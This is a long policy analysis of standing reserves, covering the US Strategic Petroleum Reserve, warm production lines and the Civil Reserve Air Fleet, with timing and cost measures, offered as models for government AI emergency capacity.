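# Strategic Reserves and Warm Production Lines as Models for AI Emergency Capacity

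## What a standing reserve is and how to measure one

A standing reserve is a supply of goods, productive capacity, people or contracts that a government or company keeps ready for an emergency. Governments pay for reserves early because an emergency can arrive faster than anyone can make the goods, open the factories or hire the people. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its industry worked almost entirely for civilian customers. According to *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain* (McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer, 2026), American industry built enough ships, rifles, trucks and aircraft within two years to support an army abroad, but most of this equipment arrived too late for the army's two million soldiers, who fought with heavy equipment from European allies. The first Patriot or Tomahawk missiles still take about two years to come off the line.

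AI emergency capacity means computing power, access to models, experts and legal authority that a government keeps ready to respond to a dangerous AI system or event. Little of it exists yet. California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reporting, but according to The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) reports that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and typically takes months to hire, when days matter. These gaps have led to interest in older reserves, which governments have run for decades and whose costs and failures are known. OpenAI (2025) named the US oil reserve as an inspiration for a national reserve of computing power, and repeated the comparison in a 2026 letter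 while acknowledging that the two differ.

### Four forms of reserve

The simplest reserve is a stock of finished goods in a warehouse or a tank. Its owner pays for the goods once, then for storage and for replacing whatever spoils, and can hand them over within hours or days. The weakness of a stock is that someone has to guess years ahead what it should contain. The Institute of Medicine's *Prepositioning Antibiotics for Anthrax* (2012) describes one way that guess could fail. Attackers could release a strain of anthrax that resists the stored antibiotic, and laboratories would probably need two days or longer to detect the resistance. Officials would have to start handing out the pills before then.

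A warm production line, or warm base, holds capacity instead of goods. The owner keeps the line running slowly, or keeps it maintained and staffed, so that output can rise without starting from scratch. A cold base, a plant that has been closed but preserved, is cheaper, but it needs repairs, new workers and new quality approval before it can produce anything.

Under a contract for private capacity, a company keeps the asset and uses it every day, while the government buys the right to call on it. Some of these contracts include a pre-emption right, which lets the government take over capacity that others normally use. The usual model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the US arrangement with airlines. Nguyen's *The Case for CASR* examines a US Space Force plan to copy it for commercial satellites, and warns that the older airlift and sealift programmes ran into problems that took decades to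 solve or that nobody has yet tested. The government may extend this model to factories. Congress put $177 million into the 2026 defence budget for a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a voluntary group of commercial manufacturers that would have to stay able to switch to military production at short notice.

The last form is a supply placed near the likely need, which differs from an ordinary stock only in its location. The Institute of Medicine committee describes a continuum from one national warehouse to a medicine cabinet in each home. Local stores allow a quicker response, according to a National Academies discussion of medical supplies, but they cost more because a single central store can serve whichever city needs it.

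Governments can combine these forms. *Preparedness with a System Integrating Inventory, Capacity, and Capability for Future Pandemics* (Li, Sodhi and colleagues, 2022) models when a combination is worth buying. In the model, a government can buy a unit of stock for *u* and store it for *h*. It can also pay a supplier *r* to reserve the capacity for one unit, and a further *s* if it calls for that unit. Each missing unit costs *p*, a price put on illness and death. In the model's last period, the cheapest plan with stock alone has a (*u* + *h*)/(*p* + *h*/2) chance of running short. Reserved capacity changes that chance to *r*/(*p* − *s*), and the government should buy it only if the new chance is smaller.

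In an example with invented prices, a unit costs $100 to buy and $10 to store, reserving one costs $20 and calling for it costs $110, and each missing unit costs $10,000. Holding stock alone leaves a 1.1 percent chance of a shortage. Combining stock with reserved capacity reduces that chance to about 0.2 percent and costs less in total.

Li and colleagues assume that reserved capacity delivers instantly. That may be a fair simplification for masks in a pandemic that lasts years, but not for an emergency that allows only a few days to respond, when the delay is most of the problem.

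### Where the time goes

A response has four steps. Somebody detects the event, and somebody with authority decides to act. The people who run the reserve then mobilise it, which may mean loading trucks, recalling crews or retooling machines, and finally they deliver. A reserve does its job when

detection + decision + mobilisation + delivery ≤ warning + tolerable delay

Warning is the time between the first sign anyone could notice and the event, and it is often zero. Tolerable delay is the time after the event during which help still prevents the harm. The time on the left-hand side starts at the first sign or, if there is none, at the event.

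Anthrax shows the sum at work. People who inhale the spores can avoid the disease if they start antibiotics before symptoms appear, and the committee put the shortest likely incubation period at about 96 hours. An attack would probably come without warning, so 96 hours is the whole right-hand side. The US plan is to finish handing out the first antibiotics within 48 hours of the decision to do so, which leaves 48 hours for detection and decision. If those two steps take 30 hours, the city finishes at hour 78 and a local store of pills adds little. If they take 60 hours, the city finishes at hour 108, and a local store that cuts 12 hours from the handing-out brings it back inside the limit. If they take 100 hours, no store of any size can meet the limit. (Late pills would still save many people, since incubation often lasts eight days or longer. The limit marks where the losses begin.)

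A reserve therefore shortens only mobilisation and delivery, so a larger stock does not speed up detection. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that Nathaniel Hupert of Weill Cornell Medical College ran a computer simulation of a large anthrax attack and found that time to treatment mattered roughly twice as much as the duration of the distribution programme. In his analysis, any delay beyond three days would overwhelm hospitals with critically ill patients.

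Good preparation can speed up the decision too, if it settles in advance who may give the order and on what evidence. McGrath and colleagues want defence contracts to contain pre-planned "switches", options for higher output that the government can activate on the first day of a war, and such terms would presumably save some argument for this reason. But a government could settle these questions without buying extra missiles, and could still neglect them with full warehouses.

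The sum also shows when a reserve is a waste. The Institute of Medicine committee calls extra local stores redundant where the existing system already reaches everyone in time. It finds them most useful in places with poor detection, because fast delivery has to make up for the late start.

### The measures

Activation is the formal order that puts a reserve to use. Decision time runs from the event, or from the first clear warning of it, to that order, so it includes both detection and decision. Notice time runs from the order to the first delivery, and ramp time runs from the order to the full planned rate of delivery.

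Notice time and ramp time can differ greatly, and it is easy to mistake a promise about notice time for one about ramp time. In 2012, the US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines, promised to get its first packages to any state within 12 hours of the federal decision. Those packages were unlikely to hold enough for everybody, and most of the supply would only begin to arrive after 24 to 36 hours.

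A reserve's sustained rate is how fast it can deliver for weeks or months, and its endurance is how long it can hold that rate before goods, crews or materials run out. Replenishment time is how long the owner needs to restore the reserve after use. Until it is restored, the country has less protection against a second emergency, or none.

Endurance matters most when one source has to cover for another. David Simchi-Levi, an engineer then at MIT, worked with the carmaker Ford on a test for this, which he describes in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*. For each supplier, he compared how long Ford could keep serving customers without that supplier (the time to survive) with how long the supplier would need to recover. The buffer is big enough if the time to survive is longer than the recovery time. For some supplier sites, Ford's time to survive was only a few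 days, and Simchi-Levi called for a careful review of their recovery times. For others it was more than 50 weeks, and Ford could halve its stock with very little effect.

Standing cost is what a reserve costs each year when nobody uses it, like an insurance premium. If a reserve costs $12 million a year and the emergency happens once every 50 years, the reserve has to prevent $600 million of damage each time to break even.

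All of these measures except standing cost have a promised value and an observed value, and the two can differ widely. Simchi-Levi found that suppliers gave optimistic recovery times because they knew the manufacturer would not accept long ones. The Institute of Medicine committee found that nobody had demonstrated the full capability of the national stockpile, and it knew of no large exercise of the 24-to-36-hour shipments. Federal reviewers scored local plans on 85 points, of which only 7 measured performance. A plan could earn full marks because officials had held an exercise, even if it went badly.

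### One need, three reserves

Suppose a country needs 100 units of some device within 30 days of an event, and its officials take 10 days to notice the event and sign the order. Each unit costs $1 million. The numbers here and in the table are hypothetical.

The government could buy 100 units for $100 million and keep them in a warehouse. The units last ten years, so it would spend $10 million a year to replace ten of them and $2 million a year on storage. It could instead pay a manufacturer $5 million a year to keep a production line warm. The first extra units would leave the factory 15 days after the order, and output would climb steadily to 50 a month by day 45. Or it could pay $3 million a year to a company that sells the device commercially. The company would promise to divert 100 units from its customers, the first within 5 days of the order and the last within 15, and 20 a month after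 that.

| Reserve | Standing cost per year | Notice time | Arrival of the 100th unit, counted from the event | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | $12 million | 2 days | day 15 | none until restocked |
| Warm line | $5 million | 15 days | day 100 | 50 a month |
| Contract | $3 million | 5 days | day 25 | 20 a month |

The stock and the contract meet the deadline, but the warm line misses it by 70 days. Even if the order went out on the day of the event, the line would not deliver its hundredth unit until day 90. If the order goes out on day 20, the stock still arrives on time, on day 25, but the contract delivers late, on day 35. If the order goes out on day 26 or later, the stock is late too.

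On these figures the contract looks like a bargain. But the company may not deliver, because an emergency that makes the government want the device may make the company's own customers want it too. Nguyen mentions a real case of this conflict from the Gulf War, when the US government had to weigh calling up private transport against the damage to a profitable summer travel season.

The warm line is most useful if the emergency lasts. Suppose the country needs 100 units in the first 30 days and 50 a month for the next five months. Meeting that need entirely from stock takes 350 units and costs $42 million a year. A stock of 117 units backed by the warm line meets the same need for about $19 million a year. The 17 extra units cover demand while the line reaches full speed, which is Simchi-Levi's test on a small scale. McGrath and colleagues envision the same sequence for a war, with stocks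 for the first 60 to 90 days and, for most goods, a surge in production after that.

Real factories are slower and more expensive than the invented one. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for the U.S. Tank Industrial Base* (1993) estimated the cost, in 1993 dollars, of three ways to keep the ability to build tanks after the US Army stopped ordering new ones. Mothballing the line would cost about $40 million a year, and the Army estimated that reaching the surge rate of 120 tanks a month would then take 72 months and $1.1 billion. Keeping the line warm at 10 tanks a month would cost about $740 million a year and cut the time to reach the surge rate to 47 months. That money would also buy 120 new tanks a year, which the Army did not need. Using the line to upgrade old tanks would cost about $650 million a year, and reaching the surge rate would take 56 months.

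Keeping the line warm at the low rate cost about $700 million a year more than closing it, and shortened the restart by 25 months. But the Congressional Budget Office expected any likely military operation to be over before any of the three lines reached full output. The faster restart would matter only against a major new threat that took years to build up. The office worried most about the six-year restart if the country was slow to recognise such a threat.

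## Holding a stock: the Strategic Petroleum Reserve

The Strategic Petroleum Reserve is the US government's emergency stock of crude oil and the largest such stock in the world. Congress authorised it in 1975, after the oil embargoes of that decade, and allowed for up to 1 billion barrels. The stock peaked at nearly 727 million barrels in 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Energy Security* (2026). By early December 2026 it had fallen to about 270 million, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. That is almost exactly its level in August 1982, when weekly records began.

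OpenAI compared its proposed stock of computing power to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The reserve offers unusually good evidence about stocks in general, because the government has held it for half a century and has opened it in five international emergencies. In the latest, in 2026, the government announced a delivery schedule that anyone could check against weekly figures.

### How the oil goes in and out

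The reserve stores its oil in 60 caverns at four sites on the coast of Texas and Louisiana. Engineers made the caverns by dissolving holes in salt domes thousands of feet underground, and one to three wells connect each cavern with the surface. To take oil out, operators pump water from rivers or lakes into the bottom of a cavern. Oil floats on water, so it rises and leaves through the well, and pipelines or ships carry it to refineries. To put oil in, operators pump it down a well, which forces out the salt water left from the last release. They have to dispose of this brine deep underground or off the Gulf Coast.

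The reserve is designed to release about 4.4 million barrels a day but take in fewer than 0.8 million. Its designers accepted slower filling because they cared most about a fast release. At these rates, replacing the oil from 90 days of full-speed release would take almost 17 months.

The water also wears away the caverns, so each cycle of emptying and refilling enlarges them and thins the salt between them. The Department of Energy, which runs the reserve, designed its caverns for up to five full drawdowns. Sandia National Laboratories, the department's geological adviser, found that 47 of the 60 caverns had at least four drawdowns left at the end of 2024.

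### Who can release the oil, and on what terms

The President can order a full drawdown after finding that a "severe energy supply interruption" or the country's international obligations require it. Those obligations come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 countries that hold oil stocks and sometimes release them together. The American share of a joint release is just over 40 percent. For a limited drawdown, the President need only find that a shortage "of significant scope or duration" exists or is likely, but may not take the stock below 252 million barrels.

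Congress can also order sales to raise money, and the Secretary of Energy can hold test sales or lend oil. In a loan, which the department calls an exchange, a company takes oil and later returns the same amount plus extra barrels, known as the premium.

Whether a company wants such a loan depends on where it expects the price to go. Suppose oil costs $100 a barrel today and the premium is 25 percent. A company that borrows one barrel has to return 1.25 barrels. Leaving aside transport and interest, it gains only if

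price today > (1 + premium) × price when the oil is due back

which here means that the later price has to be below $80. Companies will therefore borrow when they expect a shortage to pass and prices to drop steeply. If they expect prices to stay level, the oil is a bad deal for them even in an emergency.

A government that sold its barrel for $100 and bought oil back at $80 would also end up with 1.25 barrels. The exchange fixes that result in advance, and the borrower carries the risk that the price stays high. The exchange also keeps the proceeds out of the federal budget. After the large sales of 2022, Congress cancelled 140 million barrels of planned future sales but also took $10.4 billion of the 2022 revenue out of the reserve's account.

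Sales and exchanges are easy to confuse. When the government announced its 2026 release, some traders thought it was an outright sale, and the department had to explain that companies would have to return the oil (Natter, 2026, *U.S. clarifies 172 MMbbl SPR release will be oil exchange*).

### The requirement, and the releases before 2026

The department's own criteria require the reserve to deliver its first oil within 13 days of a presidential decision and reach its maximum rate within 15. The maximum, which dates from 1996, is 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, and the reserve has never run that fast. By the end of 2025 it held 413 million barrels, no longer enough to sustain that rate for 90 days. Ninety days at that rate would take 396 million barrels, and because a drawdown can remove only about 90 percent of a site's oil, the reserve would need to hold about 440 million.

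The 13 days also start only when a president orders a release. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and President George H. W. Bush ordered the reserve opened on 16 January 1991, as the American-led air war began. The decision time was 167 days. If the first oil had taken the full 13 days to arrive, the decision would have accounted for about 93 percent of the wait. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since a president who expects a war has a reason to save oil for it, and decision time alone is not enough to distinguish a patient government from a slow one. Either way, a plan that assumed oil within two weeks of the invasion would have been wrong by more than five months.

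The government released 17.3 million barrels that time, then 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and 30.6 million during the fighting in Libya in 2011. All three releases were small compared with a stock of more than 500 million barrels.

The 2022 release was far larger. In March, after Russia invaded Ukraine in late February, the President ordered the release of about 1 million barrels a day for six months, only a little over a fifth of the required rate. The department delivered all 180 million barrels, about 31 percent of the stock. That year it also sold 38 million barrels on the orders of Congress and lent almost 2 million more.

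Even at that pace the work was hard. Crews made repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes, the department postponed construction, and its staff had to negotiate with commercial terminals to find room for the extra oil. GAO calls it the most intense test of the reserve so far. It also criticises the department for never formally studying what happened, although it had studied a much smaller test sale of 5 million barrels in 2014. (A test sale is a planned event, unlike the surprise tests that the government runs on its reserve cargo ships.)

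### What it costs to keep

From 2014 to 2025, the department committed an average of about $54 million a year to upkeep: about $28 million for routine maintenance, $15 million for the caverns and slightly more than $11 million for major repairs. At $80 a barrel, the 413 million barrels in store at the end of 2025 were worth about $33 billion. If the government pays 4 percent interest on its debt, holding that oil instead of selling it costs about $1.3 billion a year, some 24 times as much as the upkeep.

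Saving on repairs therefore cuts only a small part of the standing cost and risks wasting the rest. But repairs are easy to put off because the damage goes unnoticed until somebody needs the oil. In 2014 the department found that much of the equipment had reached or passed its 25-year design life, after 15 years of postponed maintenance. Congress let it sell oil to pay for a renewal, and the department raised $1.4 billion for a project called Life Extension Phase 2.

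The department expected to finish the project between 2022 and 2024. By May 2026 it hoped to finish a much smaller version in early 2028. The pandemic raised costs, and the 2022 release disrupted the schedule. The contractor also put some new valve controls too high to reach without a ladder and painted the inside of a huge brine tank with the wrong paint. Congress had authorised no more than $1.4 billion, so the department cut the work whenever costs rose. It dropped West Hackberry, one of the four sites, from the project and cancelled a plant for removing gas from the oil after buying some of the parts.

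In December 2025 the department put the backlog of major maintenance at about $230 million, a similar scale to 2014. It had planned to spend about $20 million a year on this work until 2030. At that pace the backlog would take more than 11 years to clear, if nothing else broke in the meantime. (The department has since asked Congress for just over $30 million for 2027.)

The wells are in worse condition than the caverns. Oil and gas wells usually last 20 to 30 years, and all but one of the reserve's wells are at least 38 years old. At the Big Hill site, more than 70 percent of the wells have moderate to severe deformation in their steel casing, though Sandia thinks many of them could last another 50 years if the deformation does not speed up. At Bryan Mound, a well failed without warning in May 2024 and as much as 400,000 barrels escaped. At $80 a barrel, that much oil would be worth $32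 million, almost three times the average yearly spending on major repairs. At West Hackberry, most caverns have only one well, so a failure would leave the oil out of reach until another was drilled. The renewal project was supposed to add second wells there before the department dropped the site.

Gas in the oil is another obstacle. Oil warms underground, and warm oil gives off toxic and flammable gases, so operators may have to cool, treat or blend it before delivering it safely. In 2023, a technical committee of the department, its contractor and Sandia found that seven of the reserve's eight delivery streams could not reach their required maximum rates, either because of gas or because stocks were low.

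GAO confirms the figure that news reports repeated in 2026. As of December 2025, the department estimated that the reserve could release oil at 61 percent of its design rate and take it in at 56 percent. The loss was uneven between the sites:

| Site | Oil in store (million barrels) | Release rate possible (million barrels a day) | Design rate | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Mound | 184 | 1.50 | 1.50 | none |
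| Big Hill | 90 | 0 | 1.10 | closed for construction |
| West Hackberry | 88 | 0.75 | 1.30 | too little oil in the caverns |
| Bayou Choctaw | 51 | 0.45 | 0.52 | too little oil in the caverns |
| All four | 413 | 2.70 | 4.42 | |

Almost two thirds of the gap came from Big Hill, which was closed for the renewal work, so that part was temporary. Most of the rest came from low stocks, and more releases would widen the gap.

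Delivery also depends on the commercial pipelines and terminals that carry the oil onwards, and these had very little spare capacity. The department put the reserve's distribution capability at 53 percent of design, or about 3.4 million barrels a day, which was still more than the sites could pump.

### Why Congress sold oil to raise money

The stock was low partly because Congress had ordered the department to sell oil from it every year from 2017 to 2023. Those sales raised money for the renewal project (21.8 million barrels) and other federal spending (119.1 million barrels). Another 28.1 million barrels, sold in the 1990s, paid for closing an old site and helped reduce the deficit. Together, these sales total nearly 170 million barrels, almost exactly the size of the 2026 emergency release.

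Falling imports gave Congress an argument for the sales. American oil imports peaked in 2005, and in 2020 the country became a net exporter of petroleum for the first time since 1949. IEA members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of their net imports, so net exporters have no obligation. Much of the reserve then looked like surplus, which Congress could sell to raise money without a tax.

The weak point is that nobody had worked out how much of the oil was surplus. The department's last long-term review, finished in 2016, did not settle on a best size for the reserve. GAO has asked Congress since 2018 to set a target, but Congress has not done so. By 2026 the administration wanted to fill the reserve to 680 million barrels, about the most it can effectively hold, while the law still required the government to sell another 92.6 million by 2031.

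The war of 2026 weakened the case for a smaller reserve, though one could still be the right choice for a country that produces so much oil. As Bob McNally of Rapidan Energy Group, a consultancy, told Scripps News, being the world's biggest producer and exporter had not protected the American economy from price shocks.

### The release of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Reuters' *US to release 172 million barrels of oil from strategic petroleum reserve* (2026). The war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March, 11 days after the attacks began, the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, and President Trump authorised 172 million as the American share. The Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) gives a delivery time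 of about 120 days. At that pace, the US would deliver 1.4 million barrels a day and finish around 9 July.

The first steps went quickly. On 13 March the Department of Energy invited bids for 86 million barrels, due by 17 March, according to its *Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange* (2026). It awarded contracts on 20 March, and the first oil left the same day. The notice time was nine days, four days shorter than required. The department's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026) emphasizes this speed.

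But the Department of Energy delivered very little oil at first. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), a blog that tabulates the weekly federal figures, counted 378,000 barrels by 27 March, or 0.2 percent of the total. By 17 April, 37 days after the order, the department had delivered a little more than 10 million barrels, according to its *Energy Department Awards New Contracts from Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Advancing Emergency Exchange* (2026).

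Energy Secretary Chris Wright had told S&P Global (2026) to expect 1 to 1.5 million barrels a day. The flow reached that range in mid-May, when a record 9.9 million barrels left the reserve in one week (McCartney and Somasekhar, *Record oil draw from US emergency reserve*, 2026). So the notice time was nine days and the ramp time about nine weeks. The flow then slowed, and by 10 July, a day after the promised end date, the stock had fallen by about 99 million barrels (S&P Global, *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983*, 2026). That is 58 percent of the promised total and an average of about 0.8 million barrels a day.

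The department awarded the last contracts on 29 October, 232 days after the order. In early December the stock was about 145 million barrels lower than in March, and analysts expected it to fall to about 240 million as the rest of the contracted oil left the reserve. The release was supposed to take four months and was unfinished after almost nine. Other countries may have done worse. Wright complained in the Department of Energy's *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026) that several European members had released only a fraction of what they pledged.

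Much of the delay came from a lack of borrowers. Companies took only 45.2 million of the 86 million barrels the department offered in March. The low interest surprised the market because oil was selling for more than $100 a barrel, according to Bloomberg's *First US Oil Barrels From Emergency Release to Hit Market* (2026). Eight companies shared the March contracts, and Shell's trading arm took 16.2 million barrels, according to the Department of Energy's *Exchange of up to 86 Million Barrels of Crude Oil* (2026). On 10 June the department offered another 40 million barrels, and a single company, Vitol, took 500,000.

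The terms of the loan probably explain this. Premiums ranged from 18 to 28 percent, so to break even, borrowers needed the price to fall by about 15 to 22 percent before the oil was due back. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum and the strait began to reopen. The consultancy ClearView Partners suggested that bidders expected the price for immediate delivery to fall towards the price for later delivery, which would remove the profit in borrowing. Fighting then broke out again, and borrowers took up more than 40 million barrels of a new offer in the autumn.

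Pumps and wells seem to have mattered less. The first contracts drew on only three sites because Big Hill was out of service. Its return may have helped later, but even the record week averaged only about half the 2.7 million barrels a day that the department thought possible in December 2025.

The department could probably have moved the oil faster by accepting a lower premium or by selling it, but it would have got fewer barrels back in the first case and taken on the risk of buying oil later in the second. In an exchange, the government has to choose between speed now and a fuller reserve afterwards, and in practice borrowers' interest determined how fast the oil moved.

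While the release was still running, a hurricane hit the Gulf, and the department authorised ExxonMobil and BP to borrow up to 2 million barrels each, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE authorizes 4 million barrels of emergency oil for hurricane recovery*. The reserve could still meet this smaller emergency, but with much less oil to spare.

### Getting the oil back

The borrowers have to return more than 216 million barrels, including 44 million in premiums, starting in early 2027. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) values the premium barrels at more than $4 billion and says they come at no additional cost to taxpayers. That is fair as far as the federal budget goes, but it leaves out the risk of holding so little oil for a year or more during an unsettled war.

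Putting 216 million barrels back into the caverns would take about 16 months at the filling rate the department estimated for December 2025, and nine months even at the full design rate. The department also wants to spread the returns out so that they do not push up prices. If the stock falls to 240 million barrels, as analysts expect, and every borrower returns all the oil it owes, the stock will recover to about 456 million barrels, two thirds of what the reserve can hold.

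Filling the rest means buying oil. The department once estimated that 250 million barrels would cost about $20 billion, at around $80 a barrel. Congress has provided $171 million, enough for about 2 million barrels. The administration has also looked to Venezuela, where it announced a partnership in August that gives the US government a majority stake in 17 oil fields. Most Venezuelan oil is too heavy for the caverns, but Wright has said that the government might swap it for lighter American oil, according to Texas Public Radio's *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve is low. Here's why you should care* (2026). In the same article, Ben Cahill of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that the war has used up much of the world's spare oil, so there is less to buy.

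Plans to refill the reserve generally have a poor record. In February 2026, two weeks before the war, federal forecasters expected it to hold 430.8 million barrels at the end of the year, according to Rigzone's *How Full Is the USA Strategic Petroleum Reserve?* (2026).

Experts disagree about how low the stock can safely go. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Texas Public Radio that pumping out too much oil can damage the caverns. GAO's evidence is more reassuring, since Sandia found that the 2022 release left most caverns in very good condition and improved the shape of some. But the reserve held about 580 million barrels when that release began, and it has never been drawn down to the level it is now heading toward. Separately, Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, expects withdrawals to slow as the caverns empty.

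The legal floor of 252 million barrels will apparently not stop the current release. The floor applies to limited drawdowns ordered by the President, while the department is lending this oil under its exchange authority. The March announcement already implied a stock of about 243 million barrels, which is below the floor.

### What releases do to prices, and whether they should

In 1975 the government controlled the price of American crude oil, and the reserve was meant to prevent physical shortages. Since then prices have followed the world market. The United States is now less likely to run short of oil, but its drivers still pay more when other countries do. GAO therefore counts softening price shocks as part of the reserve's modern purpose. On the day of the 2026 decision, President Trump told a local television station that reducing the reserve "brings the prices down", according to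 E&E News' *US to release 172 million barrels of oil from strategic reserve*.

Price data alone cannot show how much the release affected prices, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without it. In late September 2026 the world price of oil was still above $100 a barrel, 47 percent higher than when the war began. American petrol peaked at $4.56 a gallon and then fell by almost 68 cents in November, when refineries were producing more and demand was dropping as it does every autumn.

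The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, so the planned American release of 1.4 million a day would add 1.4 percent to supply. In the short run people cannot easily drive less, and companies cannot quickly drill new wells. If a 10 percent change in price moves consumption and other production by only 1 to 2 percent combined, the release would lower the price of oil by roughly 7 to 14 percent while it lasted. At $100 a barrel that is $7 to $14, or 17 to 33 cents on a gallon of petrol if refiners passed all of it on. At the actual rate up to July, 0.8 million barrels a day, the effect would be 4 to 8 percent, or 10 to 20 cents a gallon.

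These are probably overestimates. By the same calculation, a complete loss of Hormuz oil would at least double the price, but the price rose by much less. Either much of the oil was still getting out, or the market adjusts more easily than the calculation assumes, in which case the release also had a smaller effect. Companies may also put borrowed oil into their own tanks. And they have to buy about 1.25 barrels later for every barrel they borrowed, which pushes up the price then.

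How much a reserve helps also depends on the size of the shock. If about 20 million barrels a day normally pass through Hormuz, the IEA's entire release of 400 million barrels equals 20 days of that traffic. A release of that size can ease a shortage and allow some time to respond, but it cannot replace the lost supply for long.

Critics object that using the reserve to counter high prices empties it before a real emergency. McNally thinks the Biden administration released too much in 2022, because the war in Ukraine disrupted supplies less than the market had feared. The Department of Energy under President Trump said the 2022 release had "recklessly depleted" the reserve. Two months after Rigzone reported that statement, the department was a month into a release of nearly the same size, which took about 41 percent of the stock, compared with 31 percent in 2022.

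In 2026 a large part of the world's oil supply physically stopped, which is close to what the reserve's founders had in mind. In 2022 the President acted on a loss that seemed likely but mostly did not happen. The law allows release for a likely shortage, and waiting for proof takes time, as it did in 1990. The 2022 decision is still easy to criticise afterwards, and releasing oil early leaves less for the next emergency. The reserve held about 580 million barrels before the 2022 release and 415 million when the Iran war began. Cahill said in September that the buffers that carried the country through the first six months of the war "have really been worn away".

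A rule written in advance could settle part of this dispute. The department told GAO that it is working on fixed triggers for releases. A trigger tied to the number of barrels lost would probably have opened the reserve within days in 2026, and might have led to a smaller release in 2022. A trigger tied to the price of petrol would have caused large releases in both years.

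## Contracting for private capacity: the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of privately owned airliners and freighters that US airlines fly for their own customers and have promised to fly for the military in an emergency. Private companies also own most of the world's computing power and keep it in use, so the fleet is a closer precedent for AI than the petroleum reserve, whose oil the US government owns.

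When the Korean War began in June 1950, the military's air transport service could assign only 100 of its 295 aircraft to the Pacific. By 10 August it had chartered 66 commercial aircraft, but arranging the contracts caused delays, and in February 1951 President Truman ordered a permanent arrangement. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993), a RAND study of the government's first use of the fleet almost 40 years later, includes this history as background.

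In March 2026 General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, told the Senate that the fleet could add 253 aircraft to the military's long-distance airlift. It had 29 airlines under contract, which he called the largest number on record (Reed 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). But Arthur (2007), in a Congressional Budget Office report, *Issues Regarding the Current and Future Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, counted 33 airlines in 2007. Airlines had then pledged 1,363 aircraft, 990 of them long-range. Reed may be counting only part of the fleet, since 253 is close to the number of long-range aircraft available for a medium-sized emergency in 2007.

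### What each side gives and gets

After an airline offers aircraft, military inspectors check its maintenance, training and crews, and the airline must have sold a comparable commercial service for at least a year, according to *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the official description by Air Mobility Command, the Air Force command that manages the programme. The Air Force has asked airlines to pledge at least 40 percent of their suitable aircraft, which for the long-range part of the fleet means those that can fly 3,500 nautical miles. The airline must also have at least four crews for each aircraft.

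An airline that joins may compete for the military's peacetime business, such as regular flights to a base in Germany. It gets no fee for joining, but the more capacity it pledges, the larger the share of this business it can win. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002), the Air Force sets the rates for these flights in advance, using a weighted average of the airlines' costs plus a return on investment.

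If the government activates the fleet, the Air Force chooses the missions and schedules the aircraft. The airlines continue to fly and maintain their aircraft, and they earn a negotiated rate per ton-mile or passenger-mile. An airline can still refuse a mission because of operational risk.

Airlines can also pool their pledges or resell the business those pledges earn. In 2006 the large express carriers, such as FedEx and UPS, pledged between 35 and 55 percent of the long-range cargo aircraft, depending on the stage of activation. But they carried less than 4 percent of the military's cargo, measured by revenue, because they mostly passed their share to charter airlines. Three charter groups received about 80 percent of the money the military spent on commercial cargo flights that year.

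This suits both kinds of company, and it also preserves spare capacity, since an airline that spent all year flying for the military would have few aircraft left to add in a war. The Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) therefore wants no more than 40 percent of a member's revenue to come from the government. In 2007 four airlines were over the limit, but they operated only 52 of the members' more than 4,000 aircraft.

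### Three stages

The government can call up the fleet in three stages. Stage I covers a regional crisis or disaster relief, Stage II a major war and Stage III a national mobilisation. Each stage includes the aircraft of the stages before it. The head of Transportation Command can activate any stage with the approval of the Secretary. In 1990, the head of the airlift command could order Stage I on his own authority, but the Secretary had to order Stage II, and Stage III also required the President or Congress to declare an emergency.

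The stages limit the harm to any one airline. Stage I takes only a handful of aircraft from each carrier and Stage II slightly more, so normal business can continue. Stage III would badly disrupt schedules, and the government has never ordered it.

Aircraft and crews must be ready 24 to 72 hours after the Air Force assigns them a mission, and this notice time depends on the stage. The Air Force considers activating the fleet only when volunteer airlines cannot meet the need, so an airline may fly voluntarily for weeks in a crisis before anyone invokes its pledge.

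| Activation | Dates | Aircraft called |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I, Gulf War | 17 August 1990 to 24 May 1991 | 17 passenger, 21 cargo |
| Stage II, Gulf War | 17 January to 17 May 1991 | at first 18 more cargo; up to 60 more passenger after the fighting |
| Stage I, Iraq War | February to June 2003 | passenger only, from a pool of about 47 |
| Stage I, Kabul evacuation | from 22 August 2021 | 18 passenger |

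### The first call-up

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Nine days later, the airlift command warned the airlines that it might activate Stage I or II, and on 17 August it activated Stage I. The decision took 15 days, compared with a notice time of 24 hours.

But those 15 days did much less harm than the 167 days before the first oil release, because airlines were already flying voluntarily. At least nine passenger aircraft and nine freighters flew before the activation. The Air Force activated the fleet when demand for passenger flights exceeded what volunteers offered. Steep rises in insurance and fuel prices had discouraged volunteers, and activation moved both costs to the military.

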